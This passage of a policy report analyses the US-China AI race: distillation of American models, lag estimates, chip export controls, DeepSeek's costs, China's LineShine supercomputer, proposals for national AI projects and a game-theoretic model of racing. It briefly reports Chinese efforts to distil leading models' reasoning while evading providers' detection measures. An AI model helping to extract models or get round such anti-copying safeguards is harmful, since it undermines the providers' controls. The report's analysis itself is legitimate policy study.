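Others give distillation less credit. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by an employee of the AI company Zyphra, says that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big gains come later from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. War on the Rocks attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and predicts that a ban on distillation would slow China but not stop it. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) called the evidence for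 Chinese distillation strong but said distillation was far from the only reason Chinese companies follow so quickly. The starting point could still save several months, because reinforcement learning teaches a model very little if the model never succeeds at the task.

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream. Chinese developers can also wait a few months and buy training data and practice environments for a fraction of what American companies paid.

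Anthropic attributes more than 180 million messages in five months to distillation by five Chinese companies. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect organised copying. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90% to 99% less data, though it expects them to find ways around its measures. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Coding is especially hard to protect, because customers can see what a model does when it edits files and runs tests on their computers. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Chinese officials defended distillation to their American counterparts as a standard technique.

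Copying can take a company only so far, and some Chinese executives worry about this limit. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. He apparently wanted to avoid trouble with Washington, and he also thought that copying Claude could help ByteDance catch up but would make Claude hard to overtake.

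### Will the lag grow to nine months?

In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware warned that the lag could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and the measures against distillation. The formula suggests that modest losses would be enough. With distillation, a lag of 6.5 months corresponds to an effective gap of four to one. If Chinese developers lost all their rented machines, which ChinaTalk estimates provide a third of their compute suitable for the most advanced training, the gap would rise to six to one and the lag to 8.4 months. Losing a tenth of the benefit of distillation as well would raise the lag to nine months, and losing all of it would raise the lag to about 15.

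This effect is smaller than the six-month delay that ChinaTalk calculated for a rule that stops half of all renting. That calculation runs to the end of 2028 and measures raw compute, which grows more slowly than effective compute, so the same loss takes longer to make up.

Lin quotes Chan, who expects the measures against distillation to hurt first, because companies use distilled data in post-training, which refines a finished model between big releases. Lost computing power hurts mainly when a company trains its next flagship from scratch. The two effects can also coincide. Zhipu designed its delayed GLM-5.5 with roughly 3 trillion parameters, and *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* in The Business Times cites a person familiar with the matter who blames part of the delay on better safeguards against distillation. Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4,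 which is built on a 750-billion-parameter model, and claims that a new design makes it as good as models three or four times its size.

Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 owes its performance to distillation. If the loss of overseas compute doubles the company's release interval to a year, Kimi K4 could be delayed until around the middle of 2027. A longer interval increases the company's average lag behind the frontier even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. The company's latest model is three months old on average with releases every six months, and six months old with yearly releases. The lag for China as a whole would grow by less, because other Chinese companies release models in between.

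Not everyone expects the gap to grow. In a scenario that the AI Futures Project published before the new restrictions, China stays three to six months behind through 2028, partly by stealing American algorithms and finished models.

### DeepSeek, from V3 to V4

DeepSeek claimed to have trained the model that alarmed investors in January 2025 for $6 million. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. The $6 million figure refers to V3, which DeepSeek trained on about 3 megawatts of power, and a rough calculation suggests it is plausible. At 1,500 watts per chip, 3 megawatts runs about 2,000 chips. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, $6 million pays for 62 days. With the chips busy 35% of the time, this gives about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. At the same rent, Meta's run would have cost about $60 million.

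So the figure is believable as the cost of renting hardware for one training run. It excludes failed experiments, staff and the smaller runs DeepSeek used to work out how to train V3. A company that wanted to repeat the achievement would have to pay for those too if DeepSeek had not published most of what it learned.

The next model, R1, added reasoning. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that DeepSeek trained it on processors that complied with American export controls. The early DeepSeek models are therefore evidence of how much a skilled team can do with weaker American-designed chips, but they show little about Huawei's chips. *Crossed Wires* (2026), an opinion column in Daily Maverick, instead credits R1 to Chinese chips.

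DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 in two versions, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters. Its own report put the larger one about level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. In CAISI's private tests it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. It also cost less to use than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven tests. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry* suggests that state subsidies and distillation may have made the low price possible, and notes that the price was irrelevant at first because DeepSeek lacked the computing power to serve many customers.

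Huawei has since relieved some of that shortage with the Ascend chips that now serve V4.1 Flash. Training is harder, and DeepSeek's earlier attempt to train on Ascend chips failed. The consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at a competitive level.

From V3 to V4, DeepSeek has stayed closer to the frontier than its chips alone would suggest, though it has not closed the gap. V3 was exceptionally efficient, but developers with many more chips could soon use its methods too.

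### What else the chips are for

A developer needs compute for much more than the final training run, so a shortage can also hurt it before or after that run. Before the run, researchers test many ideas on smaller models. Gradient Flow argues that chip shortages slow this trial and error, which produces a large part of the improvement in models. Some ideas also save little compute on a small model but a great deal on a large one, so a company without enough compute for large experiments may never discover them.

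Reinforcement learning has increased the need for chips. American companies now use more than half of their computing resources for it and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. The longer they can train a model on problems with checkable answers, the more they gain. Followers can get some of these gains through distillation, but only after the leader has released a model that incorporates them.

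After training, a model has to run for its users. Mint found in 2025 that China's chip shortage hurt most at this stage. If a developer publishes its model, other companies can serve it, which eases the shortage and frees the developer's chips for training. Suppose an American company with 16 units of compute uses half of it to serve users, while a Chinese company with one unit uses only a fifth. The American company then has ten times as much compute for training, rather than 16 times, and the Chinese company's lag is about two months shorter. But the Chinese company gives up revenue that could have bought chips.

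The number of users also matters. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* predicted in 2025 that China would match American models that year, but argued that the United States' ability to put far more AI to work would matter more. CAISI's results show that the prediction was too optimistic about Chinese models, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If two countries have equally good models and one has seven times as many chips, it can run roughly seven times as many copies. A company or an army that uses AI for millions of routine jobs may care more about how many copies it can run than about having a model that is six months newer.

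### When AI does the research

China has many human AI researchers. More than half of the world's top AI researchers did their undergraduate degrees there, and more and more of them stay. If AI systems take over much of the research, this advantage shrinks, because how many of these systems a company can run depends on its chips. The side with 16 times the compute would have roughly 16 times as many AI systems doing research, and those systems would also be better.

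The effect on the lag depends on who uses automation. If it raises g from 13 to 100 for both sides, the lag falls from 13 months to about seven, because the leader takes less time to grow its effective compute 16-fold. The follower still has only a sixteenth of the leader's effective compute. If only the leader's g rises to 100, its advantage in effective compute grows from 16-fold to more than 120-fold in a year.

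Such rapid growth may not be possible. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that if important innovations only work at large scale, automated researchers will still have to wait for larger training runs. This would prevent software alone from driving runaway improvement, but it would also favour whoever has the largest computer. Epoch AI considers the overall effect unclear. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues likewise find good evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but much less evidence of how far it will speed up AI progress.

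Chinese developers can distil the models that do this work only if American companies sell access to them. A company that automated its own research could keep its best model private for longer, and Chinese developers would then have to rely on their own chips.

### Does compute measure danger?

Gupta and Reddie reject compute as a measure of military danger. They call the assumption that risk grows with training compute the "LLM Mirage". Ukraine's armed forces run AI models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on small computers roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an Nvidia H200. Chinese developers built a dataset called *Zhousidun* for training a model to find radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Neither project needs a large cluster, so controls on the best chips would not stop them.

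The objection is a strong argument against fixed compute thresholds. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek V3 used about a twenty-fifth of that. Even if algorithms improve only threefold a year, training an equally capable model three years later takes about 4 × 10^24 operations instead of 10^26, and MIRI's catch-up estimates imply a much faster drop. A government that wants to know whether a model can help someone attack a power grid has to test the model.

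Ship recognition is a weak basis for arguing that large machines don't matter for security, because the task has a natural limit. A model that is right nearly every time has little to gain from more compute. Cyberattack and defence have no such limit, because each side gains by finding flaws that the other has missed. 80,000 Hours describes Claude Mythos, a very large general-purpose model, as the first to raise serious national-security concerns.

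Military researchers in China also seem to want more than small specialised systems. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* finds that researchers affiliated with the People's Liberation Army and the defence industry have worked on distilling the step-by-step reasoning of leading American models, and on avoiding detection while doing so. Their interest suggests the abilities of the largest models have military value. Distillation also lets a country acquire some of those abilities without the computers that produced them.

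How a country uses a model can matter more than how new the model is. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of accepting a lag of a year or two in models while putting AI into robots, drones and missile guidance faster than the United States does. In a war, a slightly older model in thousands of drones could well be more useful than a newer one that answers questions in a data centre. That advantage would disappear if the newer model could hack the drones' software or quickly design better drones, and the largest computers would matter a great deal for that kind of work.

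## Government machines: from nuclear weapons simulation to AI

Security agencies bought the world's largest computers, mainly for nuclear weapons work, for decades before companies started building AI clusters. The contest over these machines shows what can happen when a country that is behind in hardware, or cannot buy it, decides to catch up.

### What security agencies compute

American weapons designers used to check a new design by exploding it underground. The Department of Energy's *25 Years of Accomplishments* (2023) explains that fairly simple computer programs were enough because a test would reveal the mistakes. The last test took place in September 1992. According to Sandia Lab News (2024), the department set up its simulation programme in 1995 so that its laboratories could vouch for old warheads without setting one off.

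A weapons simulation divides the warhead into small cells and calculates how the pressure, temperature and radiation in each cell change over a very short time. If the designers halve the width of the cells, they need eight times as many to fill the same volume. They also have to halve the time step, or a shock wave could jump across a whole cell between one calculation and the next. The work grows 16-fold:

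work = constant / (cell width)^4

The programme's first goal was a machine of 100 teraflops (10^14 FLOP/s). Its later goal was an exaflop, 10,000 times as much, which by this formula makes the cells only ten times narrower. In practice the laboratories use some of the extra power for more detailed physics and for repeating a simulation with slightly different inputs, so a bigger computer is always useful to them.

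Computing power cannot replace test results, though, because the laboratories use measurements from old tests to correct their simulation codes. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China 45, so even with a faster computer, China could know less about whether its simulations are right. Simulation is most convincing where engineers can check it, as they did with the B61-12 bomb. They designed it to fit the F-35 fighter before the aircraft was available, and later flight tests agreed with their calculations.

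The same machines are also used for other weapons. In a Department of Commerce (2021) statement, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called supercomputers vital for "perhaps almost all" modern weapons and national security systems, such as nuclear and hypersonic weapons.

Codebreaking is an older use, but raw computing power helps little against modern encryption. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A machine that tested 10^18 keys a second would get through every 56-bit key, a common length until the 1990s, in less than a tenth of a second. For a 128-bit key it would need about ten trillion years. A country with 16 times as much compute as a rival can break keys only four bits longer in the same time. Agencies therefore look for weak passwords, faulty software and stolen keys instead.

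Intelligence analysis consists largely of inference, such as transcribing calls, translating documents and finding vehicles in satellite images. The computing required grows in proportion to the amount of material. If one chip transcribes speech 100 times faster than people talk, transcribing a million hours of recordings a day takes about 420 chips, which an agency can spread over as many sites as it likes.

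In cyber operations, many copies of a model can search for flaws at once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed 63% of the time, and at least one of 1,600 almost always will. If the chance per attempt is 0.01%, as for a well-defended target, going from 100 attempts to 1,600 raises the overall chance from 1% to 15%. A 16-fold advantage in compute therefore multiplies the chance of success most against the hardest targets. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller.

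| Use | What the machine needs most |
|---|---|
| Nuclear simulation | 64-bit arithmetic, fast memory, fast links |
| Trying encryption keys | Whole-number arithmetic, almost no links |
| Intelligence analysis | Low-precision arithmetic, a lot of storage |
| Cyber operations | Low-precision arithmetic, fast memory, many copies |
| Training frontier AI | Low-precision arithmetic, fast memory, fast links |

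### Two earlier surprises

The American programme held the speed record for much of its first decade. In 1996 its ASCI Red became the first machine to reach one teraflop, and by 2002 ASCI White at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory led the world with 7.2 teraflops. Then Japan opened the Earth Simulator, which reached 35.86 teraflops. In *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*, TOP500, which has ranked supercomputers twice a year since 1993, calls this leap unparalleled in its history.

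The Japanese machine was as powerful as the 20 fastest American computers combined, according to CBS News' *Supercomputer Shatters Speed Mark*. Jack Dongarra, the computer scientist who maintains the ranking, compared the shock to that caused by the Soviet Sputnik satellite in 1957 and called the machine a "Computenik".

The United States retook the record in less than two and a half years. Network Computing's *U.S. Wins In Supercomputer Wars* (2004) reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L, another Livermore machine, reached 70.72 teraflops in November 2004. The best American result had grown almost tenfold over that period, or about 2.6-fold a year, close to the growth rate of the largest AI machines since 2019. But the United States was an unusual follower, because it had its own chip designers and a rich customer in the weapons programme, and nobody was refusing to sell it parts. Japan used its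 machine mainly for climate and earthquake research, so losing the record did little harm to American security.

China was in a weaker position because its Tianhe-2, which led the ranking from 2013, ran on Intel processors. In February 2015 the US government put the university that built it and the centres that housed it on the Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell to them. In the Federal Register notice (2015), the government said it believed that Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine served "nuclear explosive activities". *US Agencies Block Technology Exports for Supercomputer in China*, a press summary from the Benton Institute, described the ban as a blow to Intel.

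Sixteen months later China had a faster machine built with Chinese processors. The Sunway TaihuLight reached 93 petaflops and pushed Tianhe-2 into second place, according to TOP500 (2016).

Sixteen months is too short to design a processor, test it and build a machine around it, so this story doesn't prove that bans backfire, though people often cite it as proof. China had started on its own processors years before the ban. TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93 Petaflop Machine* traces the chip back to an earlier one in the same family, which powered a Chinese supercomputer in 2011. The older chip peaked at about 140 gigaflops and the new one at about 3,060, nearly 22 times as much. The ban did not stop this generation of chip, and it probably gave Beijing a stronger reason to pay for the next.

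Chinese engineers could build fast arithmetic units before they could keep them supplied with data. TaihuLight set a speed record, but on HPCG, a second benchmark that depends heavily on fetching data from memory, it managed only 0.3% of its peak, compared with 2.8% for Japan's later Fugaku, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026).

### China leaves the ranking

Washington added more Chinese supercomputer organisations to the Entity List in 2019. It named Sugon, the Wuxi Jiangnan institute and the National University of Defense Technology as the leaders of China's work on exascale machines, which exceed one exaflop. The law firm Winston & Strawn noted in *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List* that such machines are linked to nuclear weapons and encryption. In April 2021 the government listed seven more entities, with a presumption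 that it would refuse licences. One of them was the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen (Federal Register, 2021).

Around the same time, China stopped submitting its best machines to the ranking. According to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, Chinese researchers told Dongarra that they were not allowed to submit them because officials wanted to avoid American attention. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) found credible evidence that China deployed exascale machines before any other country, for national security purposes. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) counted four certified exascale systems, all American or German, and said China was known to have several more.

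Two unlisted Chinese supercomputers, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, did not stay secret for long, because the scientists who used them wanted credit. Researchers revealed them in papers entered for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific computing. An AI cluster used only by the army would have no scientists publishing such papers, so it could be easier to hide. CSIS expects China to conceal its breakthroughs in AI, and thinks the United States might learn of a major advance one to two years late.

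### LineShine

China returned to the ranking in June 2026 with LineShine, which entered in first place and stayed there in November. The machine is at the Shenzhen centre that the US government had listed five years earlier. It runs entirely on LX2 processors, each with 304 Arm-based cores, and has no separate accelerator chips. Nobody has officially named the LX2's designer. Jon Peddie Research, a market analyst, attributes the chip to Huawei, and SMIC's 7nm-class process is the obvious candidate for making it.

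The ranking uses the High Performance Linpack (HPL) benchmark, which solves a huge set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The table combines the results in TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) with the power figures in Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

| | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit benchmark (HPL) | 2.198 exaflops | 1.809 exaflops |
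| Power during the benchmark | 42.22 MW | 29.69 MW |
| Memory-heavy benchmark (HPCG) | 0.0220 exaflops | 0.0174 exaflops |
| Mixed-precision benchmark (HPL-MxP) | 7.92 exaflops | 16.7 exaflops |

Dividing operations per second by watts gives the operations that each machine gets out of a joule:

LineShine: 2.198 × 10^18 / (42.22 × 10^6) = 52.1 billion

El Capitan: 1.809 × 10^18 / (29.69 × 10^6) = 60.9 billion

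El Capitan, the Livermore laboratory's current machine, is 17% more efficient than LineShine. With the same efficiency, LineShine would need 36 megawatts instead of 42. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that would save about $5.4 million a year, which is very little for a state that wants a record. The comparison is also uncertain, because Dongarra gives El Capitan's power as 36 megawatts, possibly counting its full capacity rather than its draw during the test. At that figure, El Capitan would perform 50 billion operations per joule, slightly fewer than LineShine.

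The two machines have almost the same theoretical peak, about 2.7 exaflops by Dongarra's figures. LineShine scores higher because it reaches 80% of its peak on the benchmark, while El Capitan reaches 66%. LineShine's lead on the memory-heavy benchmark is more impressive, since memory was TaihuLight's weak point. That lead may also matter for weapons simulations, because the National Academies found that memory rather than arithmetic often limits the speed of the American weapons codes. A Chinese laboratory with LineShine might do somewhat better than Livermore on such work if it had equally good codes and test data.

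LineShine is small by industrial standards. Its 45,360 processors equal about 3% of the number of AI chips that Huawei was expected to make in 2026. Each processor has only 32 GB of HBM, plus 256 GB of ordinary memory. That comes to about 1.45 million GB of HBM for the whole machine, enough for roughly 5,000 Nvidia B300s at 288 GB each. Even a country severely short of HBM could supply that much. China was therefore able to build a top scientific computer despite export controls, but that doesn't mean it could build a hundred times as much hardware for AI.

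### Why 64-bit speed says little about AI

A 64-bit number has about 16 significant decimal digits, and a 16-bit number has three or four at most. A physics simulation needs the extra digits because each step starts from the result of the last, and small rounding errors can grow over millions of steps. Training a language model tolerates much more rounding because its gradients are already noisy.

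Low-precision circuits are also much smaller, so AI chips give up most of their 64-bit speed to fit in more of these circuits. LineShine's processors, which have to serve many kinds of science, give up much less of their 64-bit speed.

The mixed-precision benchmark solves the same kind of equations mostly in low precision, then refines the answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit one. El Capitan runs 9.2 times faster this way than in 64-bit precision, while LineShine runs only 3.6 times faster. This reverses their order, making El Capitan more than twice as fast as LineShine, which drops to fourth place in the world.

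It is weaker still compared with an AI cluster. Dongarra puts its theoretical peak at 11 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic and about 40 in 8-bit, equivalent to between 11,000 and 20,000 H100s, or 1% to 2% of Colossus 2. Even Huawei's Horinger campus, which is not in the ranking, has at least four times as much AI computing power.

LineShine can still train some useful AI. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on LineShine that predicts the forces between atoms. The model has 11.5 billion parameters and was trained on 473 million arrangements of atoms. It needs 32-bit arithmetic, because errors in the forces would spoil the simulations that rely on them. The training ran at 1.2 exaflops, 24% of the machine's 32-bit peak, and took hours, whereas earlier methods would have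 taken weeks.

Such models could help weapons designers as well as makers of batteries and drugs. The American weapons laboratories already use computer codes to predict how new explosives will behave, and a model that covers most of the periodic table might speed up the search for them.

The same paper describes a second Chinese exascale machine, with 45,000 accelerators. The paper's results imply a 32-bit peak of about 66 teraflops per accelerator, almost exactly the H100's figure for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. They don't show how fast the accelerator is at 8 bits, but the machine suggests that China still has big computers outside the ranking. TOP500 (2026) noted in November that China had reported no other large system.

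The TOP500 ranking is becoming a poor guide to where the world's computing power is. Only 27 new machines entered the list in November, the fewest ever, because most new hardware goes to AI companies that have no interest in a 64-bit benchmark. The 500 machines together reach 19.57 exaflops.

Tom's Hardware suggests that China submitted LineShine because the machine is all Chinese, which leaves Washington nothing more to cut off, and because it was reportedly built without public money. Prestige must also have played a part. These reasons are weak evidence of what the machine does for Chinese security.

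### Government AI projects, built and announced

The shift to AI has reduced the state's influence as a buyer of computers. In the 1990s and 2000s, the American weapons programme could steer the industry. It helped fund InfiniBand, a widely used way of linking computers, and the first machine to reach a petaflop. The National Academies concluded in 2023 that the agency responsible for the weapons no longer has this influence. AI and cloud companies now decide what chipmakers design, and some design chips that they do not sell. A government that wants a leading AI computer has to buy from these companies, borrow from them or take them over.

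Proposals to do so have come much faster than machines:

| Project | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora (US) | Running at national laboratories |
| LineShine (China) | Running |
| National computing network (China) | Begun in 2022, with expansion planned for 2026–30 |
| Solstice and Equinox (US) | Announced in October 2025 for the Argonne laboratory |
| Genesis Mission (US) | Executive order of November 2025 |
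| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Head named in October 2026 |
| "Manhattan Project-like" AI programme (US) | Advice to Congress, November 2024 |

The boldest proposal, and the one with the least backing, came in 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it. The commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work). It wanted long-term government contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority for the goods they need. The commission has no money to spend and no power to compel anyone.

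The Genesis Mission is more concrete. President Trump's order told the Energy Department to join the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI research. An executive order cannot fund the work, so it depends on what Congress gives the department and what companies contribute. Trump also put a Super Intelligence Force under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, but so far this has involved only an appointment, with no computer built.

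Solstice and Equinox are the best test of whether the American government will own AI hardware on a large scale. They will use Oracle and Nvidia equipment, according to a headline in ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list* (2026). The Energy Department announced that Solstice would have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Equinox 10,000. If each chip does the 8-bit work of about 2.3 H100s, the two machines would equal some 250,000 H100s. That is more than ten times LineShine's AI capacity, but less than a quarter of Colossus 2's. Neither machine has appeared in the Top500's top ten, but this proves little because AI machines don't need to run the ranking's benchmark.

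China's national computing network is a plan to share computing power between regions, much as an electricity grid shares power. Its target for 2025 was 300 exaflops, the figure CSIS compared with the American laboratories' chips, with 60% planned for a few national hubs. According to Global Times (2026), an official at China's industry ministry claimed that the country's "intelligent computing capacity" had reached 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year.

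If the ministry counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics on AI computing usually do, its total equals about 2.6 million H100s. This is believable because it is close to the Institute for Progress study's figure of 2.7 million for Chinese chips and legal imports. It also means that China's capacity grew by a factor of about 2.5 in a year. Epoch AI gives the same growth rate for the world, so on these figures China is keeping its share of AI computing power but not increasing it.

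Most of that capacity belongs to companies and local governments and runs ordinary commercial jobs. China's five-year plan for 2026–30 calls for coordinating it better. Letting users in one province rent chips in another is much easier than using all those chips to train one model.

### How much could a state gather?

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 what an American national project could do with the same share of the economy as the Apollo programme at its peak, about 0.8% of GDP or $244 billion a year. By the end of 2027, the project could have the equivalent of 27 million H100s and complete a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, some two years ahead of the existing trend. It would need about 7.4 gigawatts of power, assuming chips more than five times as efficient as the H100 when the H100's share of the data centre's power use is included. That is near the optimistic end of the efficiency gains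 that EPRI's figures allow.

Private companies have since bought hardware on that scale. Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents installed worldwide, apparently around the end of 2025, and Nvidia is expected to produce another 23 million in 2026. In Epoch AI's count of where chips have gone since 2022, 72% went to the United States. If the same share applies to the total, the country has about 27 million. This estimate is rough because some of the new chips are still waiting for power and other companies make chips too.

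The main obstacle to a national project is now chip supply rather than money. TSMC's advanced lines are full, so a government that ordered millions of chips would mostly be taking them from American companies. The top defence priority the commission proposed would put the government's orders first, but it would not increase production.

If the US government took half of the 27 million H100-equivalents for one project and could keep them busy 40% of the time with 8-bit arithmetic, it would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in about seven months. The pool would have 12 times as much computing power as Colossus 2. At the earlier estimate of 13-fold yearly growth in effective compute, a 12-fold advantage equals a little under a year of progress.

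CSIS is also referring to pooling when it argues that one well-equipped Chinese laboratory would matter more than national totals. It compares this with nuclear deterrence, where a country can be safe with far fewer weapons than its rival.

The figures support the argument to a surprising degree. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that China has about 2.4 million H100-equivalents at home that are suitable for training the most advanced models. Half of those would slightly exceed Colossus 2:

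| Who pools half its compute | Largest American project | Largest Chinese project | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.1 million | 0.08 million | 14 to 1 |
| China only | 1.1 million | 1.2 million | 0.9 to 1 |
| United States only | 13.5 million | 0.08 million | about 170 to 1 |
| Both | 13.5 million | 1.2 million | 11 to 1 |

Pooling would close the gap only if the United States did not respond. If both countries pooled, China would be almost as far behind as before.

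These pools would also be much harder to use than the table suggests. Matching 1.2 million H100s would take about 15 sites the size of Horinger, and satellite images show perhaps three that large. The rest of China's chips are in smaller data centres. They include several generations of Huawei processors, chips from other Chinese designers and smuggled Nvidia ones, so in a joint training run the faster chips would often sit idle. America's chips are also mixed, because Google and Amazon use their own designs alongside Nvidia's.

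A state could avoid some of these problems by giving different jobs to different sites. This works well for reinforcement learning, because separate clusters can generate attempts at a task and send only the results to a central machine. Cyber operations and intelligence analysis need even less coordination. For those uses, the country's total computing power does matter, and CSIS's argument applies mainly to the largest training runs.

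CSIS expects the strategy of pooling chips to fail in the long run. Once a leading model requires millions of chips, a country that makes too few cannot make up the shortfall by pooling the ones it has.

### The case against a single national laboratory

A government that seizes chips from AI companies also reduces the money available to buy more. These companies buy hardware with revenue from customers and money from investors who expect that revenue to grow. If half of their machines went to a state project, taxpayers would have to replace the lost income, and banks, hospitals and software firms would lose services they now rely on. China faces the same problem, and its AI companies have much less revenue.

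Research would suffer too, because rival laboratories try different ideas. A single project would tend to devote its computers to the approach its leaders favoured. If they chose badly, nobody outside would have the chips to prove them wrong. Rival laboratories do waste compute by repeating one another's work, as supporters of a single project can point out, but some of that repetition uncovers mistakes.

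Governments are also slow to build large computers. In its official history, the Energy Department expected El Capitan in 2023, but the machine first led the TOP500 ranking in November 2024. A weapons laboratory that maintains 40-year-old warheads can tolerate a year's delay. But the largest AI machines are growing so fast that a late national computer might start out much less powerful than the private ones it was supposed to beat.

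China has already had a bad experience with centralising science. In 2018 Beijing gave its science ministry the responsibilities of 15 other state organisations. CSIS calls this a classic overreach that overwhelmed the ministry with administrative work, and in 2023 Beijing took many of the duties away. It then put strategy under a new party commission led by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who also heads the group that directs money to semiconductors. Ding may be able to get chips moved to a favoured laboratory, but it is much less certain that his commission would choose the right one.

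Secrecy is one of the better reasons to centralise, because guards can watch one site more closely than twenty. But with a single project, one successful spy gets everything. It would also put the strongest AI in the control of very few people, with no competitor able to check their claims about it, and it might alarm a rival into starting its own project.

The weapons programme runs on a principle of "One Program/Three Labs" rather than concentrating its work in a single laboratory. Two of them, Los Alamos and Livermore, design warheads and review each other's work. The programme bought its computers from competing companies, which then sold the technology to other customers. A similar AI project could rent a guaranteed share of several private clusters and pay more than one team to use it. Its training runs would be smaller than with full pooling, but the companies would stay in business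 and a second group of experts could point out the first group's mistakes.

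## Why rivals race and what a hardware lead changes

A government that pools its chips in one national project may only want to protect itself, but a rival can't be sure of that and may start its own project. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) follows the political scientist Robert Jervis in defining it as a situation in which a country's effort to protect its position can provoke a response that leaves both countries worse off. In an arms race, rival states build up weapons in response to each other, each trying to keep or improve its relative military strength. Either a security dilemma or ambition can start an arms race.

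### Is the contest over compute an arms race?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Scholars tend to reject the "arms race" label for AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, rather than only a weapon like a missile. They accept, however, that the wider competition could include an arms race in military AI. Paul Scharre, who published a paper against the "AI arms race" theory in 2021, accepts this narrower claim.

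The same distinction applies to compute. Companies buy most of the chips to earn money, and American companies would probably want nearly as many even if China had no AI industry. Export controls look more like an arms race, because Washington restricts chips out of fear of what China's military could do with them, and Beijing spends more on its own chip industry partly in response.

Even commercial compute can create a security dilemma, because the same cluster can be used to write software for customers or to look for flaws in a foreign power grid. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore disagree about who is ahead, and each could enter a crisis expecting to win. Chips are easier to count than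 abilities, but estimates of China's total compute still differ widely.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of teams competing to create the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and some maximum µ. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down:

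score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

| Outcome | Value to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI works | 1 |
| Another team wins and that AI works | 1 − e |
| Disaster | 0 |

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

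Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The two values are equal when

s = Δ / e

This is the equilibrium. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by overtaking it, and if the leader were less careful, it would only add risk. Once the lead is as large as e, the leader can choose complete safety.

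If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and the lead is small, at 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the runner-up, compared with 0.25 for letting the leader win. With a large lead of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

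### Hostility, numbers and knowledge

The leader's margin is random in this model, so the overall risk is an average over all possible margins. The table applies the paper's formulas with µ = 2, so capability can add up to 2 to a team's score, while dropping all precautions can add only 1.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
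|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

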